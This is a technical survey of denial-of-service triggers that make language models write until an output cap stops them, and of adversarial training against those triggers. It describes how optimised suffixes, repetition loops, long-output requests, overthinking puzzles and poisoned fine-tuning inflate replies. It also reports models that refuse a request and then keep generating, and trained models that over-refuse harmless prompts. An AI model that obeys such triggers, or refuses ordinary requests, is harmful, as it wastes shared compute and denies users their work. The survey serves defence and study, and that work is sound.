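# Adversarial training against denial-of-service triggers in language models

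## How an input can keep a language model writing

A denial-of-service trigger is an input, or part of one, that makes a language model produce far more output than the task needs. The extra text uses computing time and electricity, and on a shared service it slows other users' replies. One proposed defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs that someone chose or searched for because they make it fail, and pairs each input with the behaviour the developer wants. For denial-of-service triggers, that behaviour is a reply that ends when the task is done. It is much less clear whether the trained model also stops properly on triggers that were not in its training, and this depends partly on how a model ends a reply.

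### How a reply ends, and what a long one costs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. The text with the new token added becomes the input for the next step. The reply ends when the software picks the end-of-sequence token (EOS).

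The serving software can usually also end a reply with an output cap, a limit on the number of output tokens. Once a reply reaches the cap, the software cuts it off, even mid-sentence. Runaway output is output that continues until an external limit like this stops it. If it keeps repeating the same token or passage, it is also a repetition loop.

Every output token requires another pass through the model, so computation grows with the length of the output. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the computation for a request as a fixed amount per token, multiplied by the total number of input, reasoning and answer tokens. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer, and on hard problems they can far outnumber the answer tokens. The fixed amount is a simplification, because each pass also processes stored data about all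 the text before it, so later tokens take somewhat more computation than early ones. An attacker still adds computation mainly by making the model write more tokens, as *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Long replies also slow the service for other users. Servers handle many requests together, and although current software lets a short reply leave its batch as soon as it finishes, new requests still queue behind the long ones. Liu and colleagues simulated a service with a cap of about 32,000 tokens, where one request in ten was malicious. The malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the rate at which the service handled ordinary ones.

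### A model of stopping

The stopping probability is the probability that the next token is EOS, given everything written so far. Write $h_t$ for its value at step $t$, averaged over the replies that are still running at that step. A reply gets past $n$ tokens only if EOS fails to come up $n$ times in a row, so if $L$ is the step at which EOS appears,

$$P(L>n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t).$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that $h$ is the same at every step. The mean output length is then $1/h$ tokens, and the chance of passing $n$ tokens is close to $e^{-hn}$. The last column below uses $n = 16{,}384$, the most output tokens that OpenAI's GPT-4o allowed in 2024.

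| Stopping probability at each step | Mean length with no cap | Chance of passing 1,000 tokens | Chance of passing 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.7% | about 2 in 10³⁶ |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 61% | 0.03% |
| 0.00005 | 20,000 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 99% | 85% |

When $h$ is 0.005, replies are usually of ordinary length, and filling the cap is practically impossible. When $h$ is 0.00001, about 85% of replies fill it. A trigger can therefore work without eliminating EOS, as long as it keeps the stopping probability well below one divided by the cap, which is about 0.00006 here. The defender, in turn, needs only a single step at which $h$ comes close to one to end nearly every reply that reaches it.

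Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, proved that a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has zero probability of producing an endless reply. The model's internal values stay within a bounded region however long the text grows, which keeps the probability of EOS above a fixed positive minimum. Without such a minimum, a reply may never end even if EOS is always possible. They also built a small recurrent network in which EOS becomes unlikely so fast that about 30% of outputs never end. For a Transformer, the minimum can be tiny, so the theorem gives no useful limit on length. The theorem also assumes that the software samples from the full set of probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely token, so it never picks EOS if another token is always more likely.

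A constant $h$ describes real replies poorly. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) examined 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a set of real chatbot conversations. The exponential distribution, which a constant $h$ would produce, fitted the reply lengths for only 10.7% of the prompts, while a distribution with a much heavier tail fitted 93.1%. On average, the 99th-percentile reply length for a prompt was nearly 11 times the median, compared with about 6.6 times under a constant $h$. The paper's explanation is that the probability of stopping varies between replies, even to the same prompt, and is very low in the middle of something unfinished, such as a block of structured data. Replies with a high stopping probability tend to end early, leaving those with a low one. Ordinary prompts therefore occasionally produce very long replies even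 without an attack.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, measured the stopping probability when a dishonest provider pads replies to bill for more tokens. They tried five padding methods, from a hidden instruction to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and all five sharply lowered the average stopping probability. Strengthening a method or adding another lowered it only slightly more. They conclude that the methods converge on the same state. If this also holds for triggers sent by users, one repair through adversarial training might cover several kinds of trigger.

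There are two reasons for caution. First, the experiments used greedy decoding, under which a reply ends at a step where EOS is the most likely token. A longer reply averages that one high EOS probability over more steps, which lowers the average even if the probabilities at the other steps are no lower. Second, most of the padded replies did end, with only 131 of 10,000 reaching the cap of 4,096 tokens. A model that writes long replies but still stops may need a different fix from one that can no longer stop.

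### From sponge examples to language models

Attacks that increase a neural network's time and energy use predate today's chatbots. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observed that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. They called the more demanding inputs sponge examples and found them using several methods, including a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most demanding inputs from each round and recombines them for the next.

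Part of the gap arose because some hardware saves work by skipping zeros, and some inputs leave it fewer zeros to skip. In language models, most of the gap came from the number of tokens. Odd spellings break into more tokens than ordinary words do, and a translation model keeps producing output until it generates its end token. Sponge examples often raised the time and energy use of language models by a factor of about 30. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, inputs of only 50 characters raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a limit based on worst-case time or energy use, rather than retraining the model.

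*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the research from there. Work from about the same time attacked multi-exit models, which save computation by answering from an early layer when their confidence is high. The attack removed that saving. Researchers then found tiny edits to a sentence that made translation systems delay the end token until the output hit its maximum length. Attacks on chat models came next. The older systems matter because some of the most direct experiments on training against slowdown used them.

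A denial-of-service trigger increases the work per request, whereas a network flood, the best-known form of denial of service, sends so many requests or connections that bandwidth or server sockets run out. Gu and colleagues compare the trigger to attacks on ordinary software in which a short, carefully built string makes a text-search routine perform an enormous computation. Limits on the number or size of requests, the standard defense against floods, can let such an input through. An attacker can also send many triggers, but the method takes few resources because each request does so much damage.

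### The families of triggers

The triggers described in the research fall into five families, grouped by how they work. The families differ in whether an attacker needs access to the model's weights, whether the input looks odd, and what the extra output consists of.

The clearest early demonstration on a chat model used an optimised suffix, a string of tokens that a search program assembles and that is usually gibberish to a human reader. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used the model's gradients to search for a string of 64 tokens that would start Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on a repetitive reply. Its replies normally averaged 128 tokens. With the string they averaged 6,019, and with greedy decoding 14,613. The text turned into nonsense that failed to end, rather than simply looping. The result is now mostly of historical interest,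 because the model was small (7 billion parameters) and its successors are very different. Geiping and colleagues also remarked that a stricter output cap should have been in place.

Repeated-token triggers are designed to make the model's output loop. With a chat model, the repetition has to start in the output, because the model tends to disregard repetition in the input. *LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a repeating pattern with an automated search, so its attack is partly an optimised suffix. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the attack raised the average reply length from 298 tokens to 7,439, and 91% of replies reached the cap of 8,192. Across the twelve open models tested, the share of replies that reached the cap ranged from 46% to 100%. In the same tests, two older methods designed to delay EOS reached the cap in at most about a third of cases. Inducing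 a loop seems to delay EOS more reliably than trying to suppress it directly.

Plain-language requests can keep a model writing without any search or access to the model. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) sent nine kinds of request to nine models, with output capped at 5,000 tokens. Requests for an explicit, very large amount of text hit the cap most often, as did requests whose answers break into unusually many tokens, such as long runs of numbers written out as words. On ordinary prompts, the same models averaged between 310 and 1,933 tokens. Some models declined a request and then still wrote almost to the cap. These requests fit the definition of a trigger poorly, because someone who asks for 1,200 trivia questions and receives them has arguably got what the task needs. A developer who trains the model to stop early has to decide which long answers were legitimate.

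Reasoning puzzles are even harder to tell from legitimate use. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding problems that make reasoning models deliberate at great length. Prompts of at most 256 tokens led the target models to produce 19,263 reasoning tokens on average, and total output was six to seven times that for ordinary queries. Much of this output reads like real problem-solving. Zhang and colleagues distinguish overthinking, where the text stays on the task and the model keeps its normal way of stopping, from what they call unbounded drift, where the output no longer follows the task and the model no longer stops normally. Puzzles mostly cause overthinking, and loops are the typical case of unbounded drift, though one can turn into the other.

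Last, a planted trigger (or backdoor) works because someone put it into the model's training data or weights. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of them poisoned. Its replies to requests to repeat something then filled the 16,384-token cap, compared with about 490 tokens after fine-tuning on ten clean examples.

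### What "unseen" can mean

A claim that adversarial training protects against unseen triggers can mean several things, and some are much easier to satisfy than others. The usual evidence is a test on held-out triggers, which the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing. How much a good score proves depends on how far those triggers lie from the training examples. From the weakest test to the strongest:

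1. **A new token in a known template.** The training set contains requests to repeat one word, and the test asks for another word in the same sentence pattern.
2. **A new wording.** The test makes the same kind of demand in different language, so that a memorised sentence pattern no longer helps.
3. **A new trigger family.** Training covers, say, repeated tokens, and the test uses reasoning puzzles or optimised suffixes.
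4. **A re-optimised attack.** The attacker searches afresh against the model that has already gone through the training, and is free to use whatever weakness the training left or created.

Gao and colleagues' poisoning experiment shows how much results on the first and third tests can differ, although they were training a model to keep writing rather than to stop. Their one poisoned example asked for a repetition. The behaviour carried over to other repeated items and other counts in the same template, but not to requests for counting, recursive patterns, long articles or source code, where reply lengths did not change. A tester who tried only new words in the same template would have seen perfect transfer. A single example is an extreme case, and the effects of a broader training set might well spread further.

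The order of the last two tests is less strict than the numbering suggests, since a model could withstand a new search for suffixes and still fail on a plain request for 10,000 items. The re-optimised attack ranks highest because it is the only one of the four in which the attacker adapts the trigger to the defence. The other three use triggers fixed in advance, and a model can pass all three even though an attacker can find a similar trigger that works with an afternoon of computing time.

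## How triggers are added to training and fine-tuning

In full adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model, trains it on the attacks that succeed, then optimises new attacks against the updated model and repeats the process. Researchers developed most of this procedure for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The procedure needs some changes for denial-of-service triggers, mainly because the failure is an excessively long reply, which can take thousands of tokens to become apparent.

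### The objective

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write adversarial training for language models as a min-max problem. With a count of wasted tokens in place of their measure of harm, it becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\;\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal A(x)} W_\theta(x,\tilde x),\qquad W_\theta(x,\tilde x)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\,c(x,y).$$

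- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which the developer can change.
- $x$ is an ordinary prompt from a collection $\mathcal D$ of $|\mathcal D|$ prompts, over which the formula averages.
- $\mathcal A(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may send, such as $x$ followed by any 20 tokens. $\tilde x$ is one of them.
- $y$ is a possible reply, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability that the model writes it in response to $\tilde x$.
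- $c(x,y)$ is the number of tokens in $y$ beyond what the task needs.
- $W_\theta(x,\tilde x)$ is the average number of wasted tokens in the model's replies to $\tilde x$.

The maximum represents the attacker's search for the version of the prompt that wastes the most tokens on average, and the minimum represents the developer's search for weights that keep the waste low even on that version. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) calls the weakness a stopping-time vulnerability, meaning how easily an attacker can delay the end-of-sequence (EOS) token and inflate the output.

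Neither part has an exact solution in practice. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so the attacker's side has to be a search that settles for a good candidate. On the developer's side, the length of a reply depends on which tokens the software happened to draw, and ordinary gradient training cannot act on it directly. Developers usually minimise a loss on written replies instead. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe one with three terms, which carries over easily:

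$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{-\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid\tilde x)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid\tilde x)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log\pi_\theta(y^{u}\mid x^{u})}_{\text{utility}}.$$

Here $y^{+}$ is a reply that ends properly, $y^{-}$ is a runaway reply to the same trigger, and $x^{u}$ and $y^{u}$ are an ordinary prompt and a good reply to it. The away term resembles older methods such as unlikelihood training, which, as *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes, lowers the probability of repeated continuations. The away term also needs a limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. Without one, training could keep lowering the probability of $y^{-}$ long after it has become negligible, and damage the model. Xhonneux and colleagues put cut-offs on both the toward and away terms for this reason.

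### The procedure

1. Gather inputs that make the current model run on. They can come from published attacks, from logs of replies that hit the output cap, or from an automated search.
2. Choose a target reply for each input, ending in EOS.
3. Mix these examples with ordinary data. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, attacked 20% of the examples in each batch when they trained multi-exit text classifiers.
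4. Update the weights. Many developers train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original ones, which saves memory.
5. Attack the updated model, add whatever still works to the collection, and return to step 2.

A developer who stops after step 4 has a fixed trigger set. This is the simplest option, and the triggers need no more handling than other fine-tuning data. But they target the old model's weaknesses, so training on them stops helping once the new model handles them, even if the training has created another weakness. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes this problem in loops that arose without an attacker. After one round of training against the tokens that started loops, other tokens could start them elsewhere, and a second round had to target those.

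Step 5 renews the set of attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues generate a new pool of attacks against the latest model in every iteration. R2D2, an earlier method that several of these papers use for comparison, keeps a pool of attacks and refreshes it during training. Coalson and colleagues trained with a relatively fast attack and kept stronger ones for testing, which also makes the test fairer.

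Latent adversarial training replaces the search for text with small changes to the numbers inside the model. The changes can apply to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, or to the activations of a later layer. Because these numbers vary continuously, a gradient shows directly how to change them. For runaway output, a search could lower the probability of EOS at the end of an ordinary, complete reply $y$:

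$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log\pi_\theta(\mathrm{EOS}\mid E(x)+\delta_k,\;y)\big)\Big].$$

$E(x)$ is the prompt's embeddings, $\delta_k$ the change to them after $k$ steps, $\nabla_\delta$ the gradient with respect to that change, and $\alpha$ the step size. $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shrinks the change if it exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$. After a few steps, the developer trains the model to give the right reply despite the change. Xhonneux and colleagues use the same kind of step to make a harmful reply more likely instead. The search matters, because when they fine-tuned one model with the same method but without attacks, it gained no robustness.

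The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the perturbed prompt close to a real one, which restricts what the method can find. The method suits optimised suffixes, because their effect on the model may resemble a small change to its internal values. A small change cannot turn a question about lemons into a request for 20,000 of them, or a solvable puzzle into one with a missing fact, so plain-language triggers and reasoning puzzles have to be added to the training data as prompts.

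### What the model should write instead

Suppose a user asks for the word "lemon" 20,000 times. Even at one token per word, the full answer would exceed GPT-4o's output limit of 16,384 tokens. A model could sensibly reply in at least four ways, ending each reply with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

| Target | Reply to the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | "This line of Python prints it: `print('lemon ' * 20000)`" | Little use to someone who cannot run code |
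| Partial answer with an offer | "lemon lemon lemon lemon lemon lemon lemon lemon lemon lemon. That is 10. I can write up to 500 per reply. Shall I?" | The user can keep accepting |
| Refusal | "I can't write a word 20,000 times." | Can spread to harmless requests |
| Clarifying question | "What is it for? If you need filler text for a page, 300 words may be enough." | Stalls software that has nobody to answer |

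Refusals are the easiest targets to produce, since one sentence can serve for every trigger, but training on them can make a model refuse harmless requests. The jailbreak dataset that Xhonneux and colleagues used consists largely of commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". They found that a model trained on it with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?", because it had learned the grammar of the training prompts. A model trained to refuse "Write the word lemon 20,000 times" could similarly start refusing anything that begins with "Write" and contains a number. A model can also refuse and then keep generating text, as some models in *BenchOverflow* did.

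A partial answer, with an offer to continue, is probably the best default for plain requests to repeat a word many times. It gives the user some of what they asked for and trains the model to end a reply right after a repetition, when it would otherwise start to loop. A user who asks for "lemon" 20,000 times can still get them all by accepting the offer 40 times, but ordinary rate limits count each of those requests.

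Other trigger families need different targets. For a normal question with a gibberish suffix, the developer can remove the suffix and use the model's reply as the target. For a puzzle with contradictory or missing facts, a good target reasons briefly, points out the problem and asks for the missing fact. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such puzzles automatically in *Inducing Overthink*. They call for training on logically inconsistent inputs but did not try it.

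### How the model learns from the target

The same request can supply several training signals.

| Signal | What the training example contains |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The request and the partial answer above, ending in EOS |
| Preference pair | The request, the partial answer as the preferred reply, and "lemon" up to the cap as the rejected one |
| Single-token pair | The request and ten lemons, with an eleventh "lemon" as the rejected next token and a full stop as the preferred one |
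| Reinforcement learning | Only the request; the model writes its own reply, and a program scores it |

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the target. It takes the least compute of the four methods, but it discourages the runaway reply only indirectly.

Preference training uses both replies. *DeLoop* (2026), which trains software agents not to repeat actions, uses a standard method called direct preference optimization, with the loss

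$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right).$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training reacts to a given change from the copy. The loss falls as the model favours $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$ more than the copy does. *DeLoop* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,000 pairs, taking the looping actions from the model's own attempts.

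Agents' actions are short, but a runaway reply can be 16,000 tokens long. If $y^{-}$ is the whole reply, its probability is a product of 16,000 factors, and lowering any of them satisfies the loss. The model could learn to avoid one particular opening without becoming any more likely to stop.

Single-token pairs avoid this problem by training one decision at a time. Liquid AI uses them against spontaneous loops, and so does *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The software generates replies, finds those in which a passage repeats at least four times in a row, and cuts each one just before the first repetition. The token that began the repetition becomes the rejected one, and up to 20 alternatives that the model already considered plausible become the preferred ones. In *Jais 3*, the loss raises each alternative's score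 until it is 2 points above that of the rejected token, which makes the alternative about seven times as likely. A second term penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary. This method would need adjusting for the lemon request, because the first repetition is the second "lemon", which is too early to stop.

Liquid AI stops training early, when 35% of the preferred tokens have become more likely than the rejected one, because longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops.

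In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete replies and a program scores them, so the reward can depend on length itself. For instruction-following tasks, *Jais 3* uses

$$R=s-0.4\,P_{\text{rep}}-0.3\,P_{\text{short}}-0.1\,P_{\text{long}}-0.2\,P_{\text{lang}},$$

where $s$ is the fraction of the user's checkable instructions that the reply satisfies. The penalties, each between 0 and 1, are for repetition, for being too short, for being too long, and for using the wrong script. Unless the prompt sets its own length, the penalty for long answers starts at 1,200 words and grows with the square of the excess. An 1,800-word answer loses 0.025 points and a 2,400-word answer loses 0.1. Severe failures also cap the reward, at −0.5 for degenerate repetition and −0.25 for an answer that hits the 16,384-token limit.

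This reward was not designed for attacks, and it has two weaknesses as a defence. The repetition penalty ignores text that the prompt asks the model to repeat, which is sensible for ordinary users but leaves only the other penalties and caps to limit the lemons. More seriously, the program scores only the answer, not the reasoning before it. A reply that hits the limit while still reasoning has an empty answer and scores 0, which is better than the −0.25 for an answer cut off halfway. In mathematics and code tasks, a cut-off reply also scores 0, the same as a wrong one. On a puzzle it cannot solve, the model therefore scores no worse for reasoning until the limit than for giving a wrong answer. A defence against reasoning puzzles would need a reward that scores a short "this has no solution" above a long failure.

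### Counting EOS in the loss

*Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2025) formally defines generation as halting only at EOS, so a closing sentence such as "That is all" does not end a reply. If the target in a training example lacks EOS, or the loss skips it, the model learns to write the right words but isn't trained to stop after them.

Fine-tuning can easily produce, by accident, a model that fails to end its replies. Training software pads short examples to a common length and leaves the padding out of the loss. Many setups use the end-of-sequence (EOS) token as padding, and a careless filter then excludes the real EOS from the loss too. Another mistake is to end training replies with one special token while the server is set to stop at a different one. If the software cuts long examples to fit the training window, they lose their EOS and become examples of long replies that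 do not end.

Even when the loss includes EOS, the token may carry little weight. If the software averages the loss over all tokens in a reply, EOS accounts for 5% of the terms in a 20-token refusal, 0.5% in a 200-token answer and 0.02% in a 5,000-token report. A developer can give EOS extra weight, but the model may then stop too early. Measuring the stopping probability at the end of held-out replies, before and after training, is a useful check.

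### Starting from inside a loop

Training on a target reply teaches the model what to do at each point in that reply, but doesn't directly teach it what to do at points the reply never reaches, such as after 300 lemons. Akhondzadeh and colleagues formalize this for jailbreaks. They define the recovery probability as the chance that a model which has begun a harmful answer will still stop and refuse. They prove that two models can have exactly the same training loss on fixed refusals even though one always recovers from a given harmful opening and the other never does. The proof treats the model's behaviour at different points as independent. A real network uses the same weights at every point, so some of the training may carry over, but the loss does not guarantee it.

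For runaway output, the gap can greatly increase the average reply length even if the model rarely enters a loop. Suppose that after training, 99% of replies to a trigger end after 30 tokens, and the other 1% loop until they reach a cap of 16,384. The average is then about 194 tokens, more than six times the intended length. If the model instead escaped each loop and ended the reply after about 100 tokens, the average would be about 31.

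Some training examples should therefore begin in the middle of a loop. The developer takes a runaway reply from the model itself, cuts it off at various points, and writes an ending for each. One example might contain the lemon request, the 300 lemons the model has already written, and the continuation "I'll stop here, at about 300. I can send more if you need them." followed by EOS. The loss must exclude the 300 lemons, because training on them would mostly teach the model to write lemons.

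The single-token pairs in *Jais 3* address only the start of a loop. As Liquid AI explains, each repetition pushes the probability of the next one closer to 1, so the model needs a larger correction later in the loop. Examples cut off after 5, 50 and 500 repetitions would cover more of the loop.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid writing the recoveries by hand. The model under attack writes a reply, and a frozen copy of it, given the original prompt without the attack, supplies next-token probabilities at every point in that reply. The model learns to match those probabilities. It resisted jailbreaks better than a model trained on fixed replies. The method suits optimised suffixes, because the prompt without the suffix leads to a normal reply. It may work less well deep in a loop, because the copy has to continue the same looping text and may continue the loop. A plain request such as the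 lemons has no clean version, but the copy could instead receive the request with an added instruction to keep replies short.

### Keeping long answers long

If every request for a lot of text in the training data gets a short reply, the model can achieve a low loss by replying briefly to everything. To prevent this, the data should also include legitimate requests for long output, such as a 3,000-word story, a translation of a long document, or a complete program, and answer them in full. The best examples are worded like the triggers, so that the model cannot tell the two apart by surface features. For example, a request to list all the bones in the human body might accompany one to list 50,000 invented names. The data must include the ending of each long reply, for the reason given above.

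Reinforcement learning can also penalize replies that are too short. In *Jais 3*, a reply that follows every instruction but is less than a third of the expected minimum length cannot score above 0.2 out of 1. The penalty for short answers has three times the weight of the penalty for long ones.

Developers also train on ordinary data to preserve the model's other abilities. A quarter of the fine-tuning tokens in *Jais 3* came from an earlier training stage. Akhondzadeh and colleagues add harmless prompts to each update and penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on them. The preference version of the training by Xhonneux and colleagues uses no ordinary data, because comparison with the starting model already limits the drift. When choosing the examples, developers still have to decide how much text a given user really needs.

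### What the search costs

Searching for triggers can take far more compute than training on them. The search compute equals the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to score each one.

The usual method for finding an optimised suffix is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). At each step, it uses a gradient to suggest token swaps, tries several hundred of them, and keeps the best. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the standard setting as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 model evaluations for one suffix. R2D2 reduces this computation by improving existing suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and 5 backward passes (gradient computations) for each R2D2 training example, which matches five steps of about 513 evaluations. Their own search takes ten steps on the embeddings, each with one forward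 and one backward pass.

Denial-of-service triggers differ from jailbreaks most in how they are scored. A jailbreak search can check whether the model is likely to begin with a particular harmful sentence, but measuring the length of a reply directly requires generating the whole reply. This would be impractical with GCG, because testing 256,000 candidates at 16,384 tokens each would take about 4.2 billion tokens for a single trigger.

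To avoid this, the program uses a proxy. It places an ordinary complete reply after each candidate prompt and measures the probability of EOS at the end of that reply. A good trigger makes EOS unlikely there. Because the text already exists, the model can process all of it in one forward pass. The table below assumes a 100-token prompt with a 50-token reply for the proxy and counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

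| Search for one trigger | Model evaluations | Approximate tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Full GCG search, with the proxy | 256,000 forward, 500 backward | 39 million |
| Genetic search with complete replies of 10,000 tokens | about 60 replies | 600,000 |
| R2D2-style improvement of an old suffix, with the proxy | 2,565 forward, 5 backward | 390,000 |
| Ten gradient steps on embeddings, with the proxy | 10 forward, 10 backward | 4,500 |
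| One gradient step on embeddings, with the proxy | 1 forward, 1 backward | 450 |

The genetic search uses ten candidates, five generations and about 60 queries, as in *Inducing Overthink*. It needs few candidates because it rearranges the parts of existing puzzles, so most of its compute goes to generating the replies, which reached 32,768 tokens. Evidence for the single-step search comes from work on jailbreaks, where Xhonneux and colleagues found that one step gave about as much robustness as ten but reduced the model's usefulness slightly more.

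The savings in actual training runs have been large but uneven. On a 7-billion-parameter model and one GPU, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per update for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for their method. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per example. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the computation per step for text classifiers. Discrete search needed 22 times as much as latent adversarial training on an 8-billion-parameter model, and five to six times as much on two smaller models. Eight search steps still took about two-thirds of latent training's total computation.

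The proxy tests whether the model would continue past the end of a normal answer, so it may miss triggers whose effect appears later, such as a loop that starts after 2,000 tokens. It is also little help with puzzles, which change the reasoning from the beginning. Even actual length can be a poor guide for a search. On competition mathematics problems, the search in *Inducing Overthink* produced replies averaging 6,258 tokens when it scored only length, and 18,315 when it also scored words that signal hesitation. For these triggers, a defender probably has to generate long replies at least some of the time.

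Searching on a smaller model also reduces computation. The puzzles that *Inducing Overthink* found by searching on a 14-billion-parameter model also lengthened the replies of four larger or commercial models, by factors of 2.3 to 8.1 on one set of arithmetic problems. But if the aim is to expose the current model's particular weaknesses, the substitute must closely resemble it. He et al. ran the inner search on a trimmed copy of the model they were defending. When the copy lacked a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers, attacks succeeded against the finished classifier 33% of the time, compared with 26% when the search used the full model. When the copy lacked half, they succeeded 89% of the time.

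### Whether large models are out of reach

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, reject adversarial training as a defence for language models. They accept that it has worked against sponge examples, but call it practically infeasible here because min-max training of models above 70 billion parameters costs too much and carries an "unknown risk of degrading general capabilities". They instead recommend monitoring for users whose requests repeatedly produce maximum-length replies. They support neither objection with a cost estimate or an experiment.

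The objection that adversarial training takes too much computation holds for a discrete search from scratch at every update. At the speeds that Xhonneux and colleagues measured, the 2,000 updates of R2D2 would take about 36 days on one GPU for a model with only 7 billion parameters. The 780 updates of their own method would take about 42 minutes. If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would need roughly seven hours of the same GPU's time, spread over several GPUs because of memory. Any company that trains such models could easily do this, but the estimate is an extrapolation, since Xhonneux and colleagues did not have the computing power to test models of that size.

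Training on failures that the model produces by itself has been scaled much further. For a 2.6-billion-parameter model, Liquid AI needed about an hour on eight GPUs to collect the loops and one to two hours on a single GPU to train on them. *Jais 3* applied the same method to a model with 375 billion parameters, using 10,000 to 12,000 examples for each model in the family. Size alone therefore does not prevent developers from using this training, although the large model uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it takes less compute than its total size suggests. *Jais 3* also mentions earlier work in which a 70-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to this training than smaller ones. The collected loops arose on ordinary prompts, without an attacker.

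Even generating complete replies looks practical at this scale. Generating eight replies of 16,384 tokens for each of a thousand triggers would produce about 131 million tokens. The supervised fine-tuning of *Jais 3* used 40.8 billion, about 300 times as many, although generation uses hardware less efficiently than training on existing text. A developer who already runs reinforcement learning could add triggers to the prompts and change the reward.

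The objection still partly applies to repeated search over every trigger family. The methods that need little compute search close to existing prompts, so they may miss a new kind of puzzle or request that is very different. Finding one takes either human ingenuity or a broad search with long replies, which a developer would have to repeat for each new model. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that discusses adversarial training mainly as a defence against poisoned training data, similarly considers the method more practical for fine-tuning and small safety models than for repeated training of the largest models. It also warns that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen or adaptive strategies.

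Adversarial training can also harm a model's general abilities, as it did with the model that refused to tell a story. This risk depends on the targets and the ordinary data at least as much as on the min-max search. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models that were more robust than the R2D2 model and refused far fewer harmless requests, though their scores on standard benchmarks were slightly lower.

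## Why models fall into loops, and what training against repetition achieves

Repetition loops are the best understood kind of runaway output. Researchers have trained models against them since at least 2019, mostly to improve the quality of generated text rather than to stop attackers. The causes of loops matter for defence because training that reduces a model's general tendency to repeat could also help against triggers that were absent from the training data.

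### How a loop strengthens itself

A loop is hard to leave because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and copied each one 100 times in a row. They then recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model gave to each token in each copy. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens had become more likely. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off.

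When a model is already very likely to repeat each token, a small increase in that probability makes loops much longer. For example, a model may be repeating a ten-token sentence whose tokens all have the same probability of recurring. If the software samples from the full probabilities, the model completes on average about 0.5 more copies when that probability is 0.9, about nine when it is 0.99, and about 99 when it is 0.999.

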